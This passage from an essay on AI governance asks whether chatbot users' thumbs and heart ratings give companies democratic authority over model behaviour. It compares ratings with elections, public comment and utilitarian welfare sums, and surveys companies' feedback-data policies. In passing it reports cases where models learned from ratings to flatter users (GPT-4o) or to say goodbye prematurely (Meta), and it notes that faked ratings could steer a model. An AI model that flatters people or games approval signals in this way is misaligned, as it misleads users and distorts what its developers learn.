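Besides setting the weights, staff choose which signal to train on, how to interpret a missing rating, and which ratings to filter out. Han and colleagues considered changing the rule for combining rewards so that a heart would count only when an answer also scored high on helpfulness. This might stop the premature goodbyes, but annotators' idea of a helpful answer would then determine when users' approval counted.

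Within a week, OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about a model because users seemed to like it, and then withdrew the model even though those users had liked it. Withdrawing it was right, and would have been harder if the company had committed itself to following the ratings. This is a good reason for developers to keep the final decision, at least while their reward models learn to favour mistakes such as saying goodbye at the wrong moment. But it also means that the company decides how much influence ratings have, and can change its mind later without consulting the users who gave them.

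### What companies may do with rated conversations

Users who have opted out of training give up some privacy when they rate an answer, because OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. ChatGPT's feedback form includes a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat this way. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, though their developers can choose to share feedback through OpenAI's testing site.

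Anthropic has a similar exception for feedback, which predates its current default. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that in September 2025 Anthropic began to train on consumers' chats unless users switched the setting off. A previous policy had reserved the right to train on reported chats but otherwise ruled training out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* now explains that the company keeps a rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it and may train models on it. However, in the passage of its terms of service that ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, copied in May 2026, Anthropic states that it "will" train on material that users give feedback about, even if they have opted out.

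Anthropic does not train on its business customers' chats by default, but it makes an exception for rated chats, according to its article on commercial products. The owner of a team or enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for every member. An employer can therefore prevent its staff from rating chats, perhaps for the sound reason that it does not want its documents in a training set.

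Feedback on one Gemini conversation can lead Google to collect others. Users of the chatbot can turn off a setting called Keep Activity, and Google will then not train its models on their future chats unless they submit feedback. If they do, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying answers, updated in August 2026. Someone who complains about a bad recipe in the evening may therefore also give Google a conversation about their divorce from that morning. Trained staff review the collected material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies and keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

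Meta has no separate rule for rated chats. Its *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 2025, lists people's interactions with its AI, and related metadata, among the information it uses to develop that AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, counts feedback to the AI among these interactions. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that Meta offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, though people elsewhere could delete their chats. So, at least in late 2024, most users had no opt-out that a rating could override.

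These rules give people another reason not to rate. If a user who has opted out of training asks about an illness and gets a bad answer, giving it a thumbs-down lets the company use the conversation. Some users will decide not to rate, and ratings will then be scarcest among the people who care most about privacy and in the conversations where it matters most to them. No company has published figures showing how large this effect is. The conversation may also contain other people's details, such as the name of the former partner in the refused request, and those people have no say in whether the user rates the answer.

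All these documents set out what a company may do with a rated conversation, but they don't show what it does. A company with permission to train on a chat might use the rating as a reward, use the text for something else or never use the chat. A recent California law has led companies to disclose only a little more. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, it requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. PYMNTS reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to general categories and named no specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information that users provide but does not mention ratings. Meta's own statement on training data includes "human ratings" among the labels the company may use, without specifying whether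 they come from users or annotators.

In these documents, no company says how many ratings it trains on, how much weight they carry, how it treats unrated responses or how often its staff override the result. OpenAI's account of the April update is more detailed than most, but it mentions a signal from thumbs ratings without giving its weight. Han and colleagues published the weights they gave user ratings, but only for three experimental variants of Llama 3, so a person who presses a heart in Meta's chatbot today cannot learn from their paper how much it will count.

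## Rating compared with voting

Elections bind people who did not vote. Non-voters still have to pay the taxes that the winners set, and few people think this unfair. Ratings also leave a decision to those who choose to take part, so a defender of participation could argue that ratings should carry the same authority.

### The argument from equal opportunity

Low participation does not by itself disqualify ratings, since the winners of low-turnout elections still take office. The Parliament of Australia's *A century of compulsory voting and the character of Australian democracy* puts turnout at 59.7% for the 2024 British general election and an estimated 59% for that year's US presidential election. Turnout is far lower in many other elections. Arend Lijphart's *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout* (1998) gives figures of about 36% for Britain, Portugal and the Netherlands in the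 1994 European Parliament elections, and 5% for New York City's 1996 school board elections. By comparison, 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated at least one message, although the share is probably much lower on most chatbots.

The political theorist Ben Saunders (2011), in *The democratic turnout ‘problem’*, argues that democracy requires only that citizens have the opportunity to exercise power. Letting them decide whether to vote respects their choices and makes it more likely that decisions are made by the people they concern, since those with little at stake can abstain. Applied to chatbots, his view implies that users lose nothing by ignoring a working thumbs-down button, but have a better complaint if their employer has switched it off.

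People can also have good reasons not to vote or rate. In *Compulsory Voting*, Annabelle Lever (2008) points out that everyone has an equal vote however little they know about an issue, so a conscientious person may doubt their own judgement and abstain. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together, and cannot tell whether the answer is right, has the same reason not to rate it. Lever adds that the right to vote protects even people who never use it, just as the right to marry protects unmarried people by ensuring that nobody can marry them off against their will.

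Saunders (2025), in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*, explains one way an unused vote protects its owner. Kevin Elliott argues that citizens have a duty to vote because representatives misunderstand and neglect groups that do not. Saunders replies that turnout is hard to predict, because some people vote in one election and not in the next. If politicians ignore these occasional voters, a rival may mobilise them. He accepts that politicians may neglect a group once its abstention is habitual and expected. He also concedes that representatives may do more for those they think likelier to vote, so unequal participation can lead to unequal representation.

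A defender of ratings can add that without them, a company's staff and annotators would decide the system's values alone. Raters are self-selected, but at least the company did not choose them, and anyone who dislikes the result can rate next time. On this view, someone who could have rated but didn't seems to be in much the same position as a citizen who didn't vote.

### The argument from unequal influence

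In *Unequal Participation*, his 1996 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Lijphart argued that low turnout is a serious democratic problem because the people who don't vote are disproportionately the less well-off, who therefore have less influence. His 1998 lecture illustrates this with the Netherlands, which abolished compulsory voting in 1970. In the last compulsory election, in 1967, turnout was 93% in the least educated of five groups and about 97% in the two most educated. In the first voluntary election, it was about 70% in the two least educated groups and 87% in the most educated. The gap grew from about 4 percentage points to 17, although every citizen had the same right to vote in both elections.

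Lijphart calls this unequal turnout the "functional equivalent" of the property and literacy tests that once kept poorer people from voting, and he also likens it to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He says everyone now rejects such rules as undemocratic, and asks why an arrangement with the same effect should be tolerated. One answer is that a law barring people from voting wrongs them in a way that their own decision not to vote does not. Saunders also argues that when unequal turnout makes existing disadvantage worse, the remedy is to fix the disadvantage.

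That second answer is less useful to a chatbot developer. A company cannot do much about inequality in education, but it designs the rating system and can change how visible the buttons are and how much privacy users give up by pressing them. If some group of users rarely rates because of an obstacle the company could easily remove, the company can hardly blame society for that group's low participation.

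Nobody has published good evidence on whether raters are richer or better educated than other users. Lijphart's worry about unequal participation applies more clearly to differences researchers have measured. On BlenderBot, people were about twice as likely to rate a bad message as a good one, and Meta's users sent more hearts in personal conversations than in practical ones. Influence therefore went mainly to people whom an answer had annoyed or charmed, rather than to people who got what they needed and moved on.

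In *Compulsory Voting*, Jason Brennan and Lisa Hill debate whether the state should force people to vote. Brennan thinks compulsion is unjust, and that the typical non-voter is less informed, less rational and more biased than the typical voter. If he is right about non-voters, voluntary voting improves the electorate. Hill thinks compulsion is a reasonable imposition on liberty and that elections with high turnout are more legitimate. In *Compulsory Voting in Australia*, she argues that the objection from liberty succeeds only if the freedom to choose whether to attend a polling place matters more than representativeness, political equality and the other democratic values that compulsion can serve.

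Brennan's argument would support ratings only if raters judged answers better than other users do. There is no sign that they do, and the GPT-4o episode is some evidence that raters reward flattery. Hill's argument is hard to apply to chatbots. A company could require users to rate each answer before continuing, but many of the ratings would probably be careless. Singh (2024) reviews research on compulsory voting and finds that it reliably increases the number of invalid ballots. In Peru, a large majority of the people who voted because of a larger fine seem to have cast invalid ballots.

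### What higher turnout changes

If non-voters wanted the same things as voters, unequal turnout would make little difference to who wins. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, tested this in Australia, where the states adopted compulsory voting at different times, by comparing changes in states that had adopted it with changes in those that had not. He found that compulsion raised turnout by 24 percentage points, which raised the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. He also compared Australia with other OECD countries and found that compulsory voting increased Australian spending on pensions. Fowler concludes that democracies with voluntary voting do not represent the preferences of all citizens.

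These effects are large enough to swing many elections. Suppose turnout rose from 60% to 84% and nobody who already voted changed their mind. For Labor's share of the vote to rise by 7 to 10 points, its support would have to be about 25 to 35 points higher among new voters than among existing ones. That is possible, since compulsion brought in poorer people, but a gap that wide suggests that something else may have helped Labor too.

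Held (2023), in *Compulsory voting, turnout, and support for left-wing parties*, reanalysed the Australian case with 4,219 observations from individual districts. Like Fowler, he compared changes in places that adopted compulsory voting with changes elsewhere over the same period. He found little evidence that higher turnout directly raised Labor's share of the vote. But Labor ran candidates in more districts once voting was compulsory, which would win it votes even if the new voters were no more left-wing than the old. Changes to the electoral system and the Great Depression may also have distorted the earlier estimate.

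Studies of other countries also disagree. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* reports that compulsory voting raised support for left-wing positions in Swiss referendums by up to 20 percentage points. Singh describes one Austrian study that found no effect on any party's election results and another that found no effect on government spending. In the Netherlands, social democratic parties did better after the country dropped compulsory voting. Singh thinks compulsory voting probably moves results left on balance, but notes that American non-voters, who used to lean left, may now lean right.

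The effect of turnout depends on who stays away, and it can be large, small or the reverse of what people expect, so a developer cannot simply apply a correction from political science to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Held's finding about candidates suggests that Labor changed what it offered once it expected everyone to vote, an effect that comparing voters with non-voters would miss. Likewise, a company that expects to hear mainly from people who enjoy chatting to its model may build the model for them, and others may then have less reason to use or rate it.

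Some surveys, mostly American, have found that non-voters' policy preferences differ little from voters'. Lijphart doubts these findings. He argues that non-voters have not thought enough about politics to know what they want, and would need to discuss the issues at length before a survey could discover it. This argument makes his own theory harder to refute, but it also raises a problem for ratings. Many users have probably never considered when a chatbot should refuse to find someone's address, so they may have no settled view for a rating to record.

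This evidence does not refute Saunders. If fairness requires only an equal opportunity to vote, an election can be fair even when full turnout would have changed the winner. A preference utilitarian cannot call such an election fair, because missing preferences count as much as recorded ones. The evidence on turnout therefore matters mainly for the utilitarian standard, and the participatory argument depends on whether the opportunity to rate is like the opportunity to vote.

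### Six conditions for binding people who stay silent

When 59% of eligible voters turn out for an election, the 41% who stay home have reason to accept the result, partly because of how the election works. They could have voted on the same terms as everyone else, and nobody could vote twice. The ballot offered a definite choice, and they knew what would follow from it. Officials set the counting rule beforehand, and there will be another election. If any one of these conditions were missing, those who stayed home would have a stronger case for rejecting the result.

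Equal access is the hardest condition for ratings to meet. Companies could fix some minor obstacles by not letting employers remove the rating buttons, not treating a rating as permission to train on a private conversation, and explaining to every user what the buttons do. But only people who receive an answer can rate it, so no improvement to the buttons will give a say to others the answer affects, such as a former partner whose address a user has requested.

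Elections also leave out some of the people they affect, such as children and foreigners, but they usually include people on both sides of a dispute. A vote on whether to publish everyone's address would include people who wanted to find someone and people who wanted to stay hidden. Ratings of an AI's refusal to give out an address come almost entirely from people who wanted to find someone. This is also a problem for Saunders's argument. He values voluntary voting partly because it tends to leave decisions to the people they concern, but the person whose address is sought is among those most concerned and cannot rate the refusal.

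Ratings do not give each person one vote, because a user can rate as many answers as they receive. Suppose 90 users each see one refusal of a certain kind and give it a thumbs-up, while 10 users each see 20 such refusals and give all of them a thumbs-down. The developer receives 90 positive ratings and 200 negative ones, so 69% of the ratings are negative although 90% of the raters approve. The developer could fix this by averaging each person's ratings before combining them. But it would have to identify accounts that belong to the same person, and checking identities would make rating less private and deter some users.

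A ballot states the choice. As Saunders notes, people vote for a candidate for all sorts of reasons, but the vote counts for that candidate regardless. A thumbs-down counts against an answer without counting for any other, much like a spoiled ballot. In Saunders's view, a spoiled ballot may express dissatisfaction, but politicians cannot learn from it what the voter dislikes or what would win the voter over. If many users give a refusal a thumbs-down, the developer could drop the rule, narrow it or make the chatbot refuse more politely, and the ratings will not show which change users want. A company could instead state the choice by asking users directly, "Should the chatbot refuse to look up a private person's address?", and offering a few possible rules as answers.

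Voters never know exactly what a government will do, but they know that the candidate who wins the count takes the seat. Raters know of no comparable consequence. Companies could help by publishing what they use ratings for and how heavily they weigh them. They could not promise much about the effect on the model, because a reward model extends people's ratings to new cases in ways that its developers do not foresee. Nobody who sent Meta's chatbot a heart could have foreseen the premature goodbyes. Raters could know what their ratings would do if a company used them to choose between rules it had already written and tested, but they can know this only in part as long as the ratings pass through a reward model.

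An election's counting rule must be set before the votes are counted, because otherwise whoever counts them can choose the winner. Meta's researchers trained chatbots with two different weights for heart reactions and judged which was better after seeing the results. Choosing a weight this way is sensible in an experiment but would be fraud in an election. A developer could announce in advance which ratings it will count, how it will treat missing ones and what result will change the model.

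A company bound to follow user ratings might have to keep a harmful change because users liked it, as they seem to have liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how far an AI company has handed a decision over to a democratic process, and the scale suggests a way to avoid this problem. At level 1, the process only informs the company, which interprets the outcome as it likes. At level 2, the outcome takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance. At level 3, the company has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the agreed remit. A company at level 2 could promise to follow the ratings unless the new model failed a published test for flattery or safety, which would let it stop a bad update under a rule set in advance.

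Ratings appear to compare best with voting when people want to reverse a result. A voter may wait years for the next election, but a user can give a new version a thumbs-down within minutes. OpenAI began withdrawing its April update within days of releasing it, though users could not force it to. Users, unlike the former partner, can threaten to leave, which gives a company some reason to consider those who don't rate, just as politicians have some reason to consider people who might vote next time.

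Some changes would also be hard to undo through ratings alone. Suppose a developer responds to thumbs-down ratings by letting its chatbot answer requests for other people's addresses. Users who ask for an address now give the answers a thumbs-up. Nobody sees the refusal any more, so nobody can rate it favourably, and the people whose addresses are shared, who have most reason to want it back, are not in the conversation. After an election, by contrast, the losing side can vote in the next one on the same terms as the winners. A developer could offer a similar chance to reverse a change by reopening its rules on fixed dates, with the old version among the options.

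A company that asked set questions, counted each person once and committed itself to the answers would be holding a ballot of its users. That would be a much better basis for claiming their authority than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it would still exclude everyone else. In *Compulsory Voting*, Brennan suggests a voting lottery, which could include them. An excerpt in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Don't compel people to vote, use a voting lottery instead* (2014) describes elections in which the state picks a set number of citizens at random shortly before polling day and pays them a substantial sum to vote. Only they can vote, but everyone had an equal chance of selection. A company that drew names from the whole population, instead of from its list of accounts, might well reach people who have never used a chatbot. Those people would not have volunteered, and they would not be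 rating answers they had asked for, so the result would have little to do with voluntary user ratings.

### Abstaining without knowing about the vote

Some think that people who abstain from voting consent to the result. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Chris Grey argued that legitimacy comes from the right to vote, not turnout, and that the 39% of the British electorate who had not voted in a recent general election had implicitly endorsed the outcome.

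Even in elections, only some of the people who abstain endorse the winner. Lever notes that people may abstain because they find every party acceptable, trust none of them, doubt their own judgement or want to protest. But the winner does not need their endorsement. People who voted for the losing side did not endorse the winner either, and they have reason to accept the result because they had a fair chance to affect it. The same reason can apply to people who chose not to vote.

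Saunders and Lever defend people who leave a vote to others, and both can assume that those people know an election is taking place. Their defence cannot apply to people who did not know they had a choice. Suppose a town sets its parking rules by counting the cards that people drop into an unmarked box in the library. Any resident can use the box on any day, but someone who walked past it for years without knowing what it was for could fairly object to the new rules.

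A user can abstain from a decision about a chatbot only if they know that the rating button exists, which some do not, and that pressing it could change how the model treats other people. Someone who sees the thumbs every day may think they are a way to complain about one bad answer. If that person presses nothing, they have declined to judge an answer, which does not show that they left the rules to others. Many raters may be no better informed. A user who presses thumbs-down out of annoyance, unaware that it could affect a policy on other people's addresses, has not knowingly taken part in deciding that policy.

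A user would also need to know what happens when they don't rate an answer. In an election, abstaining adds nothing to either side's total. Meta's researchers counted a missing heart against an answer, so users had an influence even if they didn't want one. Lever defends a right to withhold judgement, and treating a missing rating as a negative one does not respect that right. A developer could leave unrated answers out of training, but the system would then learn only from the people who rate.

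Clear notices would do much to solve this problem. If a company repeatedly told users that a particular rule was under review, when the ratings would close and what would happen if they did nothing, their silence would begin to resemble a citizen's decision not to vote. The notices would not help the former partner, who would have no reason to see them and no way to submit a rating.

### Better than the developer deciding alone

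A more modest case for ratings, which doesn't depend on comparing them with elections, is that a company that listens to its users does better than one that does not. This is often true, because users find faults that staff miss. But training on ratings can also make a model worse, as it did in Meta's experiment. Whether ratings improve on the staff's own judgement depends on how the company uses them, so the company has to check the results each time.

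Even when ratings lead to a clear improvement, they do not authorise it. Suppose a company learns from ratings that its chatbot turns away many people looking for relatives they lost touch with years ago, and it writes a more careful rule that helps them without exposing anyone who is hiding. If a person in hiding asks why the company made the change, it can explain why the new rule is safe and whom it helps. Saying that users had voted for the change would add nothing to that explanation, because the person asking had no vote.

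A company would have to show that it had handed over at least part of the decision before it could claim its users' authority. Ratings now reach level 1 at most on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, since companies interpret them as they see fit. They may not reach even that. The scale measures the use of democratic processes, which require "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage, and a system in which one person can count thirty times as much as another has no obvious stage of that kind. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that a company may bind itself to a bad decision if it binds itself to a poor process, such as one that is unrepresentative or leaves participants uninformed. On that advice, developers are right to keep the final say over how ratings change their models, and they should then take responsibility for the result.

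## Rating compared with public comment

A defender of ratings can give up the comparison with voting and accept that companies should keep the final say. On this weaker view, raters only advise, as volunteers already do for governments. When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, anyone may submit a comment, and the commenters don't have to be representative of the population.

### How notice and comment works

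US federal agencies usually make regulations through a procedure called notice and comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes it in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites the public to submit "data, views, or arguments", which it collects in an online docket. It must consider the relevant material and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue.

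The law professor Nina Mendelson writes in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) that before an agency takes comments, it must disclose the data it relies on. A judge can strike down a rule that is arbitrary, poorly reasoned or contrary to the statute that authorizes it.

Suppose an agency proposes a limit on a chemical in drinking water, and an engineer comments that the test named in the rule cannot detect the chemical at that level. If the engineer is right, the agency has to fix the rule or explain why the problem does not matter, even if nobody else noticed it. The engineer may work for a water company and have little in common with the average American, but that does not affect whether the test works. Self-selection can help here, because people who know about a problem are more likely to write in about it.

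A second engineer who repeats the first one's point adds very little. ACUS recommends software that groups identical comments, and suggests that agencies could post one example of each or invite organisers to submit a single comment with many signatures. It takes no position on how much weight numbers deserve, and wants agencies to include the duplicates in any total they report. But an agency that groups identical comments still sees every argument it has to answer, because the copies all make the same one.

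Agencies can therefore reject what nearly all commenters want. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received over a million comments on a plan to let broadcasters merge more freely. According to Mendelson, 99.9% opposed the plan, but the FCC kept to it. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, Prasad compared what mass comment campaigns asked of the Environmental Protection Agency with its final rules. The requests in 19% of the comments matched the final changes on all five points, such as which substances a rule covered and when it took effect, while 54% matched on none.

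Final rules sometimes match what most commenters asked for. Balla, Beck and colleagues note in *Lost in the Flood* that the EPA's rule on which waters count as "waters of the United States" agreed with the vast majority of comments, about 90% of which came from mass campaigns. This does not show that the campaigns changed the outcome, because people also write in to support what an agency already plans to do.

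### Who comments

Mendelson cites a 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of forty federal rulemakings that each drew no more than 200 comments. Businesses submitted over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. She attributes imbalances like this largely to the effort and expense of finding a proposal, understanding it and writing a persuasive response. A carmaker with millions of dollars at stake will pay lawyers to do this work, while each driver has too little at stake to bother and would benefit from other people's efforts anyway.

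The imbalance matters more because agencies do not seem to simply follow the best arguments. Yackee and Yackee found that agencies seemed more responsive to businesses, and that the amount of information in businesses' comments could not explain this. Their finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use the comment process as a model, because it suggests that who writes a comment can matter even where officials are supposed to weigh only its content. Even an official who weighed every argument perfectly would consider only the arguments that somebody had submitted.

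Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used minutes from planning and zoning meetings held from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston to identify people who spoke about proposals to build more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file. The matched speakers' average age was about 59, compared with 51 for other registered voters, and 43% were women, compared with 51%. In Arlington, the one town where they checked property records, renters made up 39% of residents but 22% of speakers.

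Of the comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and about 15% supported it. But in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. Part of this gap may exist because the two questions were different, since a person can support affordable housing in general and still object to a building next door. Ratings have the same problem, because a user may think that chatbots should protect people's addresses and still press thumbs-down when a chatbot refuses their own request for one.

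Older people were more likely to speak, but among the speakers, age did not predict who opposed a project. Giving younger speakers extra weight would therefore have done little to change the result. Einstein and colleagues think the opposition arises because the burdens fall on neighbours, who expect traffic and building work, whereas the benefits of more housing are spread across many people. Some of the people who would move in still live in another town. Like the former partner whose address a user wants, these future residents have something at stake but are unlikely to take part.

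Making participation easier may not much change who takes part. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 Californian cities. The members of the public who spoke at them were older, whiter, more often male, more liberal and more likely to own a home than registered voters in general. Many cities let people speak remotely during the pandemic and ended this at different times. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but, apart from some effect on their ages, did not clearly change who they were. A developer that makes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons larger might likewise get more ratings from much the same kinds of people.

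### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies extra for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

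Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six marketing companies to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but the companies made up responses and attached the names of real consumers without their consent. They copied many of the names and addresses from lists they already had, and one company used details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs.

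There was just as much fraud on the side supporting net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names, and another 1.6 million fake comments came from a source the investigators could not identify.

In an earlier analysis reported by Fortune (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao tried to identify the comments that individuals had written themselves. He concluded that over 99% of these were in favor of keeping the rules. The commenters were volunteers, so their comments did not measure public opinion, but they were real objections. The FCC repealed the rules that December.

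FCC chairman Ajit Pai defended the process in letters to senators (2018). He wrote that if the FCC decided by tallying comments, it would need "calculators performing a simple count" instead of commissioners. The FCC had not checked commenters' identities, nor had it relied on comments that merely stated support or opposition. On this account, the fraud did not harm the decision, because millions of fake comments without an argument gave the FCC nothing to consider.

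Pai was defending his own decision, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes. It also means that real people who wrote only to say what they wanted had no effect. Vice reported that the final order cited no consumer comments. The broadband campaign still paid for a large number of comments. In internal documents, it described its aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, so its organisers evidently thought a large total would be useful even to an agency that does not count comments.

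Fraud of this kind also makes comment totals unreliable for other purposes. The Trump administration argued in court that the number of comments on a climate rule helped show the rule's importance. *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine*, in The Regulatory Review, replied that the number could not be a legitimate sign of importance because it was so easy to inflate.

Mendelson objects to ignoring the number of comments altogether. An agency that regulates arsenic in drinking water has to estimate how many cancers a lower limit would prevent, which is a technical question. It also has to decide how much risk people should have to tolerate, and scientific training does not settle that. She finds that agencies seem to discount comments about values even when they are numerous, and thinks this undermines the claim that rulemaking is democratic. She suggests that a large number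 of these comments should at least prompt an agency to investigate and deliberate further, though they should not bind it as a vote would. Agencies unwilling to do this, she suggests, should admit how limited a role public participation plays.

### Whether raters can be advisers

The comparison with comments works well for some ratings. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug and a user presses thumbs-down, the dose is wrong regardless of who pressed the button, and the developer can check it. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a similar case. OpenAI took feedback on false answers from ChatGPT's buttons and text boxes, added other labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. Self-selection affects which errors users report, but not whether a given report is correct.

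The refusal to find a former partner's address is different, because the developer cannot look up whether the refusal was right. From a thousand thumbs-down ratings, the developer learns only how many raters disliked being refused. It could have guessed that many would, and the ratings contain no argument it had not already considered. The defender argued that advisers need not be representative. That is true of someone who supplies a reason, such as the engineer, but when a group's only advice is how many people want something, that advice is likely to be wrong if the group is unrepresentative.

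Training makes the problem worse because it turns each rating into a number. Suppose 10,000 users press thumbs-down after a chatbot refuses to give them someone's address. Another user, who works with stalking victims and was testing the chatbot, presses thumbs-up because she has seen what can happen when an abuser finds someone. An agency that received these views in writing could group the 10,000 complaints into a few arguments, and it would have to answer her argument too. A reward model gets 10,000 negative labels and one positive label, so it will learn to predict that users dislike the refusal, and the developer never learns what she knows about stalking.

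This also removes the protection Pai relied on, which was that a fake comment with no argument gives an agency nothing to consider. A fake thumbs-down counts as much as a real one unless the developer detects it, so anyone who wanted to change a model's behaviour would have a better reason to fake ratings than the broadband industry had to pay for comments.

A rating usually comes with a conversation, which may contain the reason for it. The user may have typed "that dose would kill a child" before pressing the button. An employee who reads the conversation can then find the reason and act on it, and this may be the best way to use ratings as advice. Mendelson proposes something close to this, in which a sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings would prompt the company to investigate but would not settle the matter. But a company can train on ratings without anyone finding the reasons for them.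 When Meta's reward model learned that goodbyes tended to get hearts, a person reading those conversations could have seen that many of the users were just leaving.

No one has to answer a rating, either. Few of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who wrote to OpenAI reported any follow-up, and a private reply would do less than a published one. When an agency has to answer objections in public, other people can see whether it has avoided a difficult one, and a court can make it reconsider. A company that relaxes its rule on addresses after many thumbs-down ratings does not have to disclose the change or explain it.

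### Written feedback with published replies

Collecting written reasons would be a start, and OpenAI has done this since ChatGPT's launch through a comment box with checkboxes for faults such as a harmful or untrue answer. In December 2022 the company also ran a contest that offered $500 in credits for the best reports of risks and harms. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface still encourages brief, individual, one-way feedback on the model's performance and discourages users from discussing an issue or responding as a group. A person who writes in the box cannot see whether others have raised the same point or whether someone has answered it.

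To resemble notice and comment, the process would have to begin with a proposal. A company might publish a draft rule on requests for addresses, explain its reasons and invite comments from anyone, with or without an account. It would then group the repeated points and publish an answer to each serious one before adopting the rule. The former partner would probably never hear of the draft, but a charity that helps stalking victims might, and it could explain what the people pressing thumbs-down do not know or have no reason to mention. This would be a real improvement on ratings. It would also differ from the invited panels some developers have consulted about their models' rules, because the company would not choose who took part.

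The company would also have to treat the comments as arguments. If it used a model to sort them into positive and negative and then trained on the totals, it would again be counting volunteers' opinions, as it does with ratings.

Even a well-run comment process would lack some of what supports an agency's rule. No judge would strike down a developer's rule for ignoring a strong objection, although the developer could agree in advance to let an outside body send the rule back. An agency also acts under a statute passed by an elected Congress, so public comments add to authority it already has. A developer has no such mandate. Answering comments well would show that it had listened and reasoned carefully, which is valuable, but would not give it the public's authority to decide.

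Commenters, like raters, would be volunteers. Evidence from federal rulemaking suggests that many of the most polished submissions would come from businesses that sell products built on the model. That is tolerable if the company has to answer arguments on their merits, but much less so if the number of submissions sways it. Thumbs ratings could still help the company choose which rules to put out for comment, since they show which refusals frustrate users most. They would not reveal a rule that hurts only people outside the conversation, so the company would also need to let non-users ask for a rule to be reopened.

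## Counting every affected person's welfare equally

A preference utilitarian judges the ratings by whether their total rises and falls with the welfare of everyone the model affects, and does not need raters to resemble voters or advisers.

### What equal counting requires

John Stuart Mill attributed to Bentham the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", and took it to mean that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. An election gives one vote each to someone who barely cares about the result and someone whose home depends on it, but on Mill's reading the second person affects total happiness far more, because more of that person's happiness is at stake.

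The philosopher Peter Singer similarly argues for equal consideration of interests, a principle that gives similar interests the same weight no matter who has them. He imagines a rescuer with two doses of morphine and two earthquake victims, one in agony from a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gash. Equal consideration favours giving both doses to the person with the crushed leg, even though this treats the victims unequally, because a second dose would relieve more pain in that person than a first dose would in the other. By the same reasoning, a former partner who would have to move house if a user found their address has a stronger claim than a user who is merely curious about it.

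Utilitarians also need an account of what makes a person better or worse off. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi rejects Bentham's answer, happiness, because people want more than pleasant experiences. Parents want their children to be happy, not just to believe that their children are happy. Most people would refuse a life of imaginary success and respect even if they could never tell it from the real thing. Harsanyi therefore measures people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer.

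Harsanyi thinks, however, that ethics should count people's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, rather than their actual ones. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. B would be quite ineffective and drug A is the best treatment, so Ron's informed preference is for A. In earlier work, Harsanyi drew much the same distinction between "manifest" and "true" preferences.

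A thumbs-up is at best a sign of an actual preference. Ron might well press thumbs-up if a chatbot recommended drug B, and he might press thumbs-down if it recommended drug A. Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs. A developer has to infer them from what people choose and say, and from what it knows about their mistakes.

### Welfare and the rating total

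Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the old one. A utilitarian would tell it to estimate the total change in welfare:

W = Σ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the amount by which the new version makes person i better or worse off, judged by that person's informed preferences, and the sum runs over all affected people. If the developer simply subtracts thumbs-down from thumbs-up, it can expect a different total:

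R = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of exchanges person i has with the chatbot, pᵢ is the chance that the person rates any given exchange, and sᵢ is the rating, either +1 or −1. A reward model is more complicated than a sum of ratings, but if it learns only from ratings, it has no other source for the information they leave out.

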